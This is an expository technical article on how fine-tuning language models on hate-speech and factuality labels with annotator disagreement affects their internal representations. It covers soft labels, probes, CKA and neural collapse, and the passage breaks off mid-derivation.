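# How fine-tuning on data with annotator disagreement changes a model's internal concepts

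## Disagreeing annotators, soft labels and internal concepts

Annotator disagreement occurs when people give different labels to the same item. It is common when people judge text for harm, toxicity or truthfulness. Developers who train on such judgements collect several labels per item, turn them into a training target, and adjust a language model until its outputs are close to the targets. Researchers usually measure the result from those outputs, for example by checking how often a classifier agrees with the majority of annotators. The model represents each text internally as a long list of numbers, and concepts such as toxicity correspond, at least roughly, to patterns in those numbers. Training on disputed judgements may change these patterns, or it may change only the last step, which turns the patterns into an answer. Two models with the same outputs on a test set can therefore differ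 internally, and may give different outputs on new text.

### One post, three training targets

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) asked three crowdworkers to label each of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab as hate speech, offensive or normal. A contested item is one whose annotators did not all choose the same label, such as a post that two of them called hate speech and one called offensive.

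Mathew and colleagues used majority vote, which labels the post as hate. Its training target is a hard label, meaning a single class. As probabilities in the order hate, normal, offensive, the target is [1, 0, 0], the same as for a post that all three annotators called hate. Mathew and colleagues set aside 919 posts that had no majority because each annotator chose a different label.

A soft label preserves the split between annotators by giving each class a probability, here the share of annotators who chose it. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained three classifiers on HateXplain, all built on BERT, a small, old language model still used in many classification studies. They trained one of the three on soft labels, where the example post's label was [0.67, 0, 0.33].

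Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the two targets train the model toward different outputs. If the target gives class *k* the probability q_k and the model gives it p_k, the loss is −Σ q_k log p_k. With the hard label, this reduces to −log p(hate), which is zero only when the model gives hate a probability of 1. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model gives hate two thirds and offensive one third. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw class scores is p − q. If the model already outputs the soft label's proportions, the gradient is zero with the soft label, but with the hard label it is −0.33 for hate and +0.33 for offensive. The next training steps on the hard label therefore raise the score for hate and lower the score for offensive.

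The third option is a per-annotator model, which predicts each annotator's label separately. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built one in *Dealing with Disagreements*. A shared BERT network turns a text into 768 numbers, and each annotator has a separate output head, a small final layer that maps those numbers to that annotator's label. For the example post, the target is now hate for the first two heads and offensive for the third. Training adds up the three losses and uses the sum to correct the shared network. If a single head received all three labels, the sum would be three times the soft-label loss. With separate heads, the labels no longer conflict, because the model can match every annotator exactly, provided that the 768 numbers capture whatever makes the annotators differ.

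Getting one answer for a new post requires combining the heads' predictions. Davani and colleagues took a majority vote, while Muhumuza and colleagues, who had heads for 106 annotators, averaged the heads' probabilities. Both methods still aggregate, but after the shared network has trained on the individual labels.

### From error to information

The older view treats a label that differs from the rest as a mistake. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a statistical method that assumes one hidden true label per item and estimates it together with each annotator's error rates. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces a family of models back to this method. These models use disagreement as evidence of how reliable the annotators are, and they assume that no item is ambiguous.

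Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against the assumption of a single truth. They asked crowdworkers which medical relation a sentence expresses between two terms. Everyone agreed on a sentence that describes antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers disagreed about another sentence, on spraying DDT against the insects that carry typhus while antibiotics were scarce, because it only hints that antibiotics treat the disease. The spread of answers thus measured how clearly the sentence expressed the relation. Aroyo and Welty also held that more detailed guidelines raise agreement without raising quality, since they push annotators into choices they may not believe in. They still counted a worker as low quality if that worker kept disagreeing with the crowd and rarely agreed with any other individual. In their data, the distribution of answers stabilized at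 about 15 workers per sentence. A soft label from three annotators, whose values can only be multiples of one third, is a rough estimate by comparison.

Annotators also disagree on tasks that aren't subjective. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) reviews cases as basic as labeling parts of speech, where annotators differ over whether "out" in "get out" is a particle or an adposition. According to the same review, 64.3% of items in Phrase Detectives, a corpus about what pronouns and other phrases refer to, show disagreement, but ambiguity accounts for only 12.6% of those cases. A good deal of disagreement may therefore carry little information about the text.

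In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the competing views cannot all hold. Plank distinguished errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible variation, but considered telling them apart an open problem. Plank also divided training methods into those that resolve variation, such as majority voting and discarding low-agreement items, and those that embrace it, such as soft labels and per-annotator heads.

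Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, developed the second camp's position into a programme they named perspectivism. In its weak form, researchers collect many labels per item but may reduce them to one afterwards. In its strong form, they keep all the labels through training and evaluation, which requires a perspectivist dataset, one that preserves every annotator's label. There is still a case for the single label in some tasks. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, describe Röttger and colleagues' distinction between descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own judgements, and prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a fixed policy. If annotators are applying a platform's written definition of hate, a 2–1 split means that somebody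 misapplied the policy or that the policy is unclear, whereas if the platform asked them what they find hateful, the split is a valid result that shows how their judgements differ.

The newer view has not displaced the older one. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), reviewing research from 2020 to 2025 at seven conferences, still describe a "consensus trap" in which annotation practice treats disagreement as technical noise. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, take a position between the two views. They treat labelling as measurement and separate the difficulty of the item from annotator bias and temporary situational noise. They also offer a diagnostic for whether a shared truth or an individual one suits a task better.

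### Where a split label comes from

Xu and Jurgens sort the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotator. The data can cause disagreement when a text is ambiguous or lacks context. The example post may contain a slur that members of the targeted group also use among themselves, and nothing in the post shows who wrote it. Task factors include unclear instructions, the choice of scale, the layout of the interface and the order of the items. Annotators who must choose between hate and offensive can split over a post that they would rate only slightly differently on a five-point scale of severity.

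Annotator factors cover stable traits such as moral values, group attributes such as race or political orientation, and inconsistency. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Xu and Jurgens also warn against inferring a person's judgement from their group, since demographic attributes explain labels in some tasks but hardly at all in others.

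These sources of disagreement interact, and a 2–1 split does not show which of them produced it. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this for HateXplain, where one annotator may simply have misread the post. Xu and Jurgens distinguish systematic from random variation, which is probably the more important distinction for a model's internals. If an annotator always sets a higher bar for hate than the others, a network can learn that regularity from the text and the annotator's identity. A misreading follows no such pattern, so the network can only memorise the label. Experiments that flip labels at random therefore imitate misreadings but not systematic differences between annotators.

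Few of these studies examine the models' internals. Xu and Jurgens list interpretability among the field's open problems because most explanation methods assume a single label per item and offer little insight into where a network encodes the differences among annotators.

### Fine-tuning and hidden states

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers that represents the input at that point. BERT's base version has 12 layers, with 768 numbers in each vector. A readout then turns the last layer's hidden state into class probabilities or the next word.

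Fine-tuning takes a model that has already trained on a large general body of text and continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *Low-rank adaptation*, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on instead. Where a layer would multiply its input x by a weight matrix W, it now computes

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

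where A first compresses x to a few numbers, *r* of them, and B expands the result to full size. For a 768-by-768 matrix and *r* = 8, the add-on has 12,288 trainable numbers against 589,824 in the original. B starts at zero, so the model begins training with its behaviour unchanged. After training, as *BaLoRA* (2026) sets out, developers can merge the add-on into the weights as W + BA, and the model then runs at its former cost.

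The add-on can change the output of any one matrix only within *r* directions, although later layers may turn a narrow change into a broad one. Until the add-on is merged, researchers can run the same posts with it switched on and off and compare the hidden states. The difference is representation drift, a change in a model's hidden states for the same inputs after further training.

### Directions and probes

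A concept direction is a direction in the space of hidden states along which a concept such as toxicity or truth varies. A simple way to find one for toxicity is to subtract the average hidden state of harmless texts from that of toxic texts. If v is this difference scaled to length one, and h is the hidden state of a new text, the projection v·h measures how far the text lies along the direction. A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait, such as dishonesty. Researchers can compute it the same way, from responses that show the trait and responses that do not.

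Researchers can also find a concept's direction by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes w·h + b from the hidden state h and assigns the text to the concept when the result is above zero. The direction is w, and b sets the cut-off. After fine-tuning, researchers can keep the w and b they fitted on the original model, which is called a frozen probe, to test whether the same direction and cut-off still identify the concept. They can also fit new values to the fine-tuned model's hidden states, which is called a refitted probe, to test whether any linear classifier can detect the concept there.

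Probes have two limits that matter especially for contested items. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it when it answers. Probes also need labels, and a probe trained on majority votes learns to detect what the majority considers hateful. A prediction scored as an error on the example post may therefore match the third annotator's opinion.

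### Comparing whole sets of hidden states

Some studies skip the individual concept and ask how much the hidden states have changed overall. The usual score is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought into the comparison of neural networks. Run the same *n* posts through the model before and after fine-tuning. Put the hidden states in two tables, X and Y, with one row per post, and subtract from each column its mean. In its common linear form,

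$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula is easier to grasp from another side. For each model, compute the similarity (the dot product) of every pair of posts, which gives an *n*-by-*n* table. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. It is 1 when the posts relate to one another in the same way in both models, up to a common scale, and 0 when the two sets of relations have nothing in common.

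CKA doesn't change when the whole space is rotated or uniformly scaled. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this because networks that differ only in their random starting weights can arrive at equivalent solutions in different coordinates. CKA also subtracts the mean, so adding the same shift to every post's representation doesn't change it either. This is a serious limitation for studying concepts. If fine-tuning moved every post the same distance towards "toxic", CKA would stay at 1 while a frozen probe started to flag harmless posts. If fine-tuning rotated the space, CKA would also stay at 1, but the frozen probe could fail altogether.

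CKA may respond only weakly to the changes it does register. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components, the directions along which hidden states vary, from the last layer of BERT, starting with the least important. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two networks with different random initializations. CKA did not reach that threshold until they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had already fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. A concept that occupies one direction of modest variance among 768 could probably change substantially with little effect on the CKA score.

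The opposite failure also occurs, where CKA changes sharply but the model's function barely does. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a demonstration in which moving the hidden state of a single item lowered CKA from 1 (identical) to almost 0, while the classes remained as separable as before. Davari and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, also changed the score at will with little effect on the models' behavior. The standard estimate can also be too high on small samples, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, but an unbiased version corrects for this. Contested items are usually a smaller set than the full dataset, so anyone who computes CKA on them alone has reason to use the corrected version. None of these tests involved annotator disagreement, but the weaknesses come from the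 formula and so apply to any data.

### Four changes behind one change in output

The training loss on the example post depends only on the model's output probabilities, and many different internal changes can produce the same output. Kornblith and colleagues point out, for example, that multiplying the hidden states by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the output exactly the same. So if fine-tuning raises the model's probability that the post is hate from 67% to 95%, we can't tell from that alone what changed inside the model. The later sections group their evidence by four possible explanations.

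First, fine-tuning can change only the final readout, which maps hidden states to an answer, while the hidden states stay the same. This happens when developers train a new output layer on top of a frozen network. A chatbot may likewise learn to answer "harmless" about a text that its earlier layers still represent as harmful.

A threshold shift changes the score an item needs to be included in a class, but not how the items are ranked. If a plainly hateful post scores 3 on some internal scale of hate, the example post 1 and a mild insult −2, a threshold of zero puts the first two in the hateful class. Raising the threshold to 1.5 removes the example post without changing the order of the three. The shift can come from a change in the readout's constant term or from all the hidden states shifting together.

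Fine-tuning can also change the concept direction. The direction for hate might track contempt for a group at first, then track slurs after training on majority votes. The example post and the mild insult might then swap places in the ranking. Simply rotating the space also changes the direction, but the ranking stays the same once researchers refit the probe. Researchers should therefore check the ranking before concluding that the concept's content has changed.

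Finally, the hidden states of hateful and offensive posts may come to overlap so much that no linear probe can separate them. A nonlinear classifier might still do so, which means that a linear probe's failure doesn't prove the classes are inseparable.

| What changes | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final readout only | Works as before | Works as before | Exactly 1 |
| Threshold | Ranks items as before; its cut-off may be wrong | Works, with a new cut-off if the hidden states shifted | 1 if all hidden states shift alike |
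| Concept direction | Ranks items worse | Recovers the classes | 1 under pure rotation, otherwise lower |
| Separability | Fails | Fails | Lower, perhaps only slightly |

Real fine-tuning can combine several of these, and different layers can show different ones. If a probe fails on contested posts, its result also needs to be compared with the original model's, because the concepts of hate and offence may have already overlapped on those posts before fine-tuning.

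## What annotators disagree about when they judge harm

Two annotators may label a post differently because they have different thresholds for calling something hateful, or because they have different concepts of hate. Annotators who differ only in threshold would rank a set of posts in the same order, while those with different concepts would not. For example, one may look for slurs and the other for contempt towards a group, so each flags posts that the other accepts.

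Disagreement about thresholds and disagreement about concepts produce different patterns of labels. Suppose annotators A and B score posts identically on a shared scale of harm, but A flags posts that score above t_A and B flags posts that score above t_B. If t_A is lower, A flags everything that B flags and possibly others. A can never flag only the first of two posts while B flags only the second, because the first post would have to score both higher and lower than the second. Such crossed judgements are evidence that A and B have different concepts of harm, unless one of them made a mistake.

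When annotators differ only in threshold, a model can reproduce their labels with one concept direction and a separate threshold for each annotator. The majority label of three such annotators always matches the label of the one with the middle threshold, so training on it requires at most a shift in threshold. If annotators judge by different concepts, the model needs at least two directions, and a majority vote mixes the concepts. For example, if one annotator flags slurs, another flags contempt and a third flags threats, the majority vote flags posts that contain at least two of the three, a rule none of the annotators follows.

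### Hate or merely offensive

Muhumuza and colleagues found that 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain are contested. In 405 of the 950 contested test posts (42.6%), annotators were split only between hate and offensive. The other 545 received at least one vote for normal. Muhumuza and colleagues interpret the splits between hate and offensive as a difference in thresholds, with annotators agreeing that a post is harmful but disagreeing about where offence becomes hate.

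They also report that annotators disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts, compared with 50.5% of hateful and 35.5% of normal ones. The difference is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that annotators have particular trouble separating offensive posts from hateful ones. If the three labels form a scale, offensive is in the middle, so ordinary variation at its borders with normal and hateful would make it the most contested label.

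A more direct test compares the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. For posts split between hate and offensive, Muhumuza and colleagues measured how much each pair of annotators' highlights overlapped using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words both highlighted divided by the number that at least one highlighted. Among pairs with different labels, 73.1% scored 0.3 or more and 58.2% scored above 0.5. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The average was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.77). This is evidence against the explanation that the splits came from people skimming and missing the slur, because that should have made pairs with different labels overlap less.

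A score of 0.3 is a low bar, however. Two annotators who highlight two words each and share one of them score 0.33, and in a short post with a single slur, nearly everyone will highlight the slur. Overlap also doesn't show whether annotators differ in their thresholds for harm or in their concepts of it, because one may highlight a slur as an attack on a whole group and another as a crude insult to one person. The test is therefore stronger evidence that disagreement doesn't come from inattention than that it comes from different thresholds.

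With three annotators per post, it is hard to rule out error as the cause of disagreement. Suppose every post had one correct label out of two, and each annotator independently got it wrong with probability e. The three labels would then disagree with probability 3e(1 − e). An error rate of 20% would leave 48% of posts contested, almost exactly the share in HateXplain. That error rate isn't absurd, given that the annotators studied by Abercrombie and colleagues were inconsistent about a quarter of the time.

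Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic reasoning in context, reviewed their disagreements to find the causes. They sorted each disagreement into one of four categories: an error, a case where both answers were correct, a consequence of an earlier disagreement about the same comment, or none of these. Only disagreements in the last category clearly need to be explained by differences in thresholds or concepts. The third category shows that one difference in interpretation can produce several conflicting labels, so counting those labels separately can overstate how much annotators disagree.

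### A hundred raters per conversation

More raters per item make error easier to recognise. If 100 people each had a 20% chance of error, every item would have about 20 dissenters, so an even split would need another explanation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings from about this many people per item for conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the smaller of their two sets, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. The larger set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 raters each, from India and the United States. DICES is a perspectivist dataset that also records raters' demographics, including gender, age group and race or ethnicity.

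Raters of the smaller set answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall rating of the conversation was unsafe. About 33% of the overall ratings were unsafe, just over 60% were safe, and the rest were unsure.

Trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority label in 34% of them. The experts chose unsafe and the crowd safe in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. This is roughly what we would expect if both groups judged harm on the same scale but the experts had a stricter threshold. The 4% could reflect different criteria or noise. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they were probably applying a policy while the crowd gave its own opinion.

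The overall label can hide which kind of harm each rater saw. Two raters may both call a conversation unsafe, one because of misinformation and the other because of bias. A model trained on the overall label would receive the same target from both. DICES keeps the answers to the separate questions, so researchers can check for these differences.

Demographic comparisons within DICES are less clear. Latine raters agreed with one another more than other groups did on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but white raters scored higher on two other measures, including the share who chose their group's most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

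### Spread-out ratings and opposed ratings

Graded scales add information that a choice between safe and unsafe discards. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, distinguish how widely ratings vary from whether annotators take opposite sides. They measure opposition with

$$\text{Opposition Index}=2\cdot\min(P_{\text{low}},P_{\text{high}})\cdot(1-P_{\text{mid}})$$

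where the three P's are the shares of annotators who chose the low, middle and high parts of the scale. The index is 1 when half the annotators are at each end and 0 when one end is empty.

On a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 and 1 count as low and 3 and 4 as high, the ratings 0, 2, 2, 2, 4 have a variance of 2 but an index of only 0.16, because most annotators chose the middle rating. The ratings 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 have a lower variance, 1.2, but a higher index, 0.8. Selecting contested items by variance alone would rank the first item above the second, although only the second divides the annotators into two camps.

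Zhang and Çöltekin discuss a comment that criticises men for calling their girlfriends degrading names. Three annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive. They say some annotators react to the quoted words and others to the speaker's intention. If so, the annotators are using different concepts of offensiveness, and a model would have to represent the words and the intention separately to reproduce both judgments.

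A high disagreement index on one item can't show whether annotators have different concepts of harm or one camp is just much stricter. It would help to know whether the same people are strict on other items too. If the stricter camp on one item is the more lenient one on another, a single scale of strictness doesn't fit their ratings. The index can't show this because it doesn't track who gave which rating.

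Zhang and Çöltekin also tested whether the text alone predicts disagreement. They trained small networks on sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) from three datasets on offensive language, hate speech and toxicity. The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was moderate, between about 0.3 and 0.45. The networks did worse on polarised items, predicting a polarisation index of about 0.4 where the true value was close to 1. Such items are rare, and two of the datasets have only around four or five annotators per item, so one or two careless ratings can produce a high index. Part of the polarisation may also come from annotators' ideology or experience, which a model can't infer from the text alone.

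### One gradient for two groups of annotators

Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, looked for differences in concept directly, as directions in a space of text vectors. They used 44,813 annotation records from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of the University of California, Berkeley, all for comments about people of colour. About three quarters of the records came from white annotators. Each comment became a weighted average of its words' vectors, taken from GloVe, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector. After compressing the averages to 62 numbers, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki fitted the regression

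$$y=\alpha+\beta\cdot x+\gamma m+\delta\cdot(xm)+\varepsilon$$

where y is the comment's hate-speech score, x its vector and m the annotator's group, white or of colour. The vector β is the direction along which scores rise for everyone. The number γ moves all of one group's scores up or down by the same amount, like a threshold shift. The vector δ shows how the direction itself differs between the groups.

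The dominant direction is shared by both groups and runs from civic discussion and praise for the achievements of people of colour to slurs, calls for extermination and comparisons with vermin. The whole model explains about 66% of the variance in scores. The difference in direction between the groups is statistically significant but explains only 1.9% of the variance that the shared direction and the group shift leave unexplained, or roughly 0.65% of the total. White annotators' scores were slightly more sensitive to explicit vocabulary of attack and contagion, while the scores of annotators of colour were more sensitive to material that depends on context, such as Spanish-language quarrels within a community. When Ostrowicki and Plisiecki repeated the analysis with another set of GloVe vectors, the difference was still significant, but the words that characterised it changed.

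These results are consistent with the two groups largely sharing a concept. They provide little evidence about thresholds, because the score comes from a statistical model that had already adjusted for how harshly each annotator rated. The adjustment may cause a larger problem, because models of this type normally estimate one severity per comment. If that estimate was used as the score for every annotator of a comment, two people who disagreed about the comment would have the same y, and δ could only reflect which comments each group rated.

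Individuals can differ a lot even when δ is small, because the analysis places all annotators of colour in one group, and opposite differences within a group cancel out. Averaged word vectors also lose word order, so they can't distinguish a quoted insult from a direct one. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki treated the records as independent even though the same comments and annotators recur, which probably overstates the statistical certainty. A fine-tuned language model might also represent the groups' judgements quite differently from GloVe.

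*ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of the group that a post targets with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders gave higher ratings than members for posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings for some other content. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the disagreements were more evenly split between the two directions. A single lower threshold for outsiders cannot explain this pattern, because it would raise their ratings for every target. A separate threshold for each target group could still fit the data, but a model would then have to represent whom a post is about as well as how toxic it is.

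### Disagreement about a missing fact

People who share a concept and a threshold can still disagree if they imagine different circumstances. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted community use among themselves. Twenty-one annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities judged 100 posts for each of three slurs. They said whether a moderation system should report each post if its author belonged to the community, and whether it should if the author did not.

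For two of the three slurs, annotators tended to want fewer posts reported if the author was a member of the group the slur targets. Annotators usually have to guess who wrote a post, and different guesses produce different labels. Extra directions in a model's hidden states won't supply this missing fact, so the model may instead learn a default assumption about authors. Scores from Perspective API, an automated moderation tool, differed from the share of annotators who wanted a report by an average of 0.22 when annotators assumed the author was outside the group, and 0.30 when they assumed the author was a member.

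Annotators still disagreed when they were told who the author was. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than random. For the decision to report, alpha was between −0.06 and 0.25 across the slurs and the two assumptions about the author. In interviews, annotators connected their judgements to their own history with the words. The study was small and recruited from networks for AI researchers, but it gives a reason not to treat a single label as the correct answer for a whole community.

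### Disagreement about truth and factuality

Factual questions may leave less room for different concepts, since annotators can check an answer against evidence. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) provide a large comparison in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*. They turned search engine questions into claims and asked crowdworkers whether a section of a Wikipedia article supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral. Two people judged each section, and if either found evidence, three more judged it.

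Annotators agreed fully on 63,201 sections. They split between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366, between "refuted" and "neutral" on 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" on 6,248. About five in six of these disagreements involved "neutral", which suggests that annotators differed in how much evidence they required. The rest are harder to explain this way, because annotators drew opposite conclusions from the same section.

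One claim in the dataset is that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild, but according to the article, the sweet kind has added basil. Whether readers think the article supports or refutes the claim depends on how strictly they interpret "the same". Other claims lack context. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the United Kingdom but false in the United States.

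Annotator error explains only part of the disagreement. Thorne and colleagues reviewed over 12,000 tasks and found that annotators had broken the guidelines in 3.2% of them. Even if five annotators had labeled every section, independent errors at that rate would leave about 15% of sections contested. The actual share was at least 24%, and about 37% if the three counts don't overlap.

The border between "refuted" and "not enough information" is similarly unclear in *HoVer* (2020), a dataset of claims that require several pieces of evidence. Suppose the claim is that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the evidence is that he starred in a 2010 film by an English director. Some annotators will call the claim refuted, although Bale could have appeared in another film that year. According to *HoVer*, where annotators draw the line can vary with their knowledge and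 perspective. In a check of 100 claims, another annotator chose the majority label only 63% of the time.

Research on hallucinations, meaning statements in a model's output that its source doesn't support, gives similar results. *FaithBench* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.748 for telling consistent summaries from ones with unwanted hallucinations. Alpha fell to 0.679 when harmless additions counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable cases had a separate class. Annotators with different thresholds on a scale of severity would produce this pattern, though the classes may also mix severity with other considerations, such as whether an unsupported addition is true.

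Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of disagreement about hallucinations either. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition on detecting hallucinations, used five annotators per item, and they often disagreed. A check of 200 labels from ten annotators, including the five fastest, found a possible reason for every label, although this is a lenient test because a careless label can have a possible reason too.

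Political disagreement about truth seems to depend partly on information. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had liberal and conservative raters judge whether 374 articles were misleading. Liberals and conservatives disagreed less when raters searched for evidence or reviewed links that others had found. The same evidence should have helped less if the two sides had held entirely different concepts of a misleading article. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of politicians' statements, found no evidence that workers rated statements from their own political side as more truthful. Workers overestimated the truthfulness of statements from the Australian Labor Party regardless of their own affiliation.

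Labels that look like facts can also depend on how a dataset combines its annotators' judgments. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two sets of news summaries in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* In SummEval, a summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it the top score of 5, so a summary scored 5, 5 and 4 is labelled a hallucination. In QAGS-C, a sentence passes if two of three experts accept it. The same three opinions can therefore produce opposite hard labels, and a model trained on both datasets would learn from two different thresholds for the same concept.

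Atasoy and a co-author then judged cases where the original label conflicted with at least one of two language models. Each used their own definition of hallucination, and they agreed with each other on 87.8% of 41 cases from QAGS-C and 83% of 100 from SummEval. When both models' labels differed from the original, the pair's final label matched the models' in 71% of QAGS-C cases and 87% of SummEval cases. Some of the original labels were probably mistakes, but the pair had read the models' explanations first, which may have influenced them.

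## What theory predicts when labels conflict

The training loss depends on annotators' labels, not their reasons. If two annotators label a post "hate" and one labels it "offensive", the immediate effect on the model is the same whether the third misread the post, has a higher threshold for hate or has a different concept of it. Part of what happens to a contested post's hidden state can therefore be derived mathematically, without knowing why the annotators disagreed. The existing results are exact only for simplified networks, and most describe networks after very long training. Most of the supporting experiments used images, simple stories or invented languages rather than contested text.

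### How each label changes the scores

For each class *k*, a classifier's readout computes a raw score z_k, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities, p_k = e^{z_k} / Σ_j e^{z_j}. With the annotators' shares q_k as the target, which add up to 1, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L=-\sum_k q_k\log p_k=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}-\sum_k q_k z_k$$

Differentiating by z_k turns the first term into p_k and the second into q_k, so

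$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_k-q_k$$

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) write this gradient as q − p, where q is the model's probabilities and p is the annotators' shares.

The gradient also reaches the hidden state h. The readout computes each score as z_k = w_k·h, where w_k is the weight vector for class *k*, so the gradient with respect to h is Σ(p_k − q_k)w_k. When p and q are nonzero only for hate and offensive, the gradient is a multiple of w_hate − w_offensive, so training on a post that divides annotators between those two classes pushes the post's hidden state along a single line.

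How far training pushes the two scores apart depends on the target. For the post with two votes for hate and one for offensive, the model matches the soft label when it gives hate twice the probability of offensive. The gap between the scores is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and the push stops. Under the majority label, the push on each score is 1/(1 + e^gap), which shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. It is 0.33 at a gap of 0.69, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The gap keeps widening until the developers stop training or weight decay, a penalty on large weights, balances the push.

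Developers can also show the model one annotator's label at a time. Suppose they draw a label y at random, with probabilities q, each time the post comes up. The gradient is then p − e_y, where e_y is 1 for the drawn class and 0 for the others. The average of e_y is q, so the average gradient is p − q, exactly as with the soft label. The individual gradients vary around this average, and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh show by how much:

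$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p-e_y\rVert^2=\lVert p-q\rVert^2+1-\sum_k q_k^2$$

The added variance is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 4/9 for the example post, zero for a unanimous post and 2/3 for a post with three different labels. Once the model matches the example post's soft label, a draw of hate pushes the hate score up and the offensive score down by 1/3 each, and a draw of offensive pushes them the other way by 2/3 each. Hate is drawn twice as often, so the pushes cancel over time. The noise affects only the difference between these two scores and leaves the score for normal unchanged.

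The equivalence holds only if developers keep redrawing the labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did this in an image experiment, and the method matched soft labels. If developers draw a label once and keep it, it is an ordinary hard label, which a large network can memorise.

A smaller network, or one that trains only briefly, may be unable to memorise individual posts and will instead average over similar ones. *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels* (2025) assumes that each human label is a random draw from the item's true soft label. In a large group of similar posts that each annotator would call hate with probability 2/3 and offensive otherwise, one annotator per post gives 67% hate labels. A majority vote among three annotators gives 20/27, or 74%, and raises the network's best score gap from 0.69 to 1.05. Both rise further with more annotators per post. Majority voting therefore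 exaggerates the more common view even when the network memorises nothing.

### Neural collapse under majority vote

Networks that can memorise their training sets show a more drastic effect. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers after they had stopped making any errors on the training set. Across three network architectures and seven datasets, they observed a pattern they named neural collapse:

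- The last-layer hidden states of all training items in a class converge to the class average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1), so three classes end up 120° apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle.
- The readout's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's average.
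- The network's answer for an item becomes the class with the nearest average.

To explain the pattern, Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed a simplified model of a network. A real network computes h from the text. In the unconstrained-features model, h is a free variable, and the optimiser may place each training item's vector wherever it likes. The reasoning is that a large enough network can map almost any training item to almost any vector. Training then amounts to minimising

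$$\sum_i L(Wh_i,\,q_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\lVert h_i\rVert^2$$

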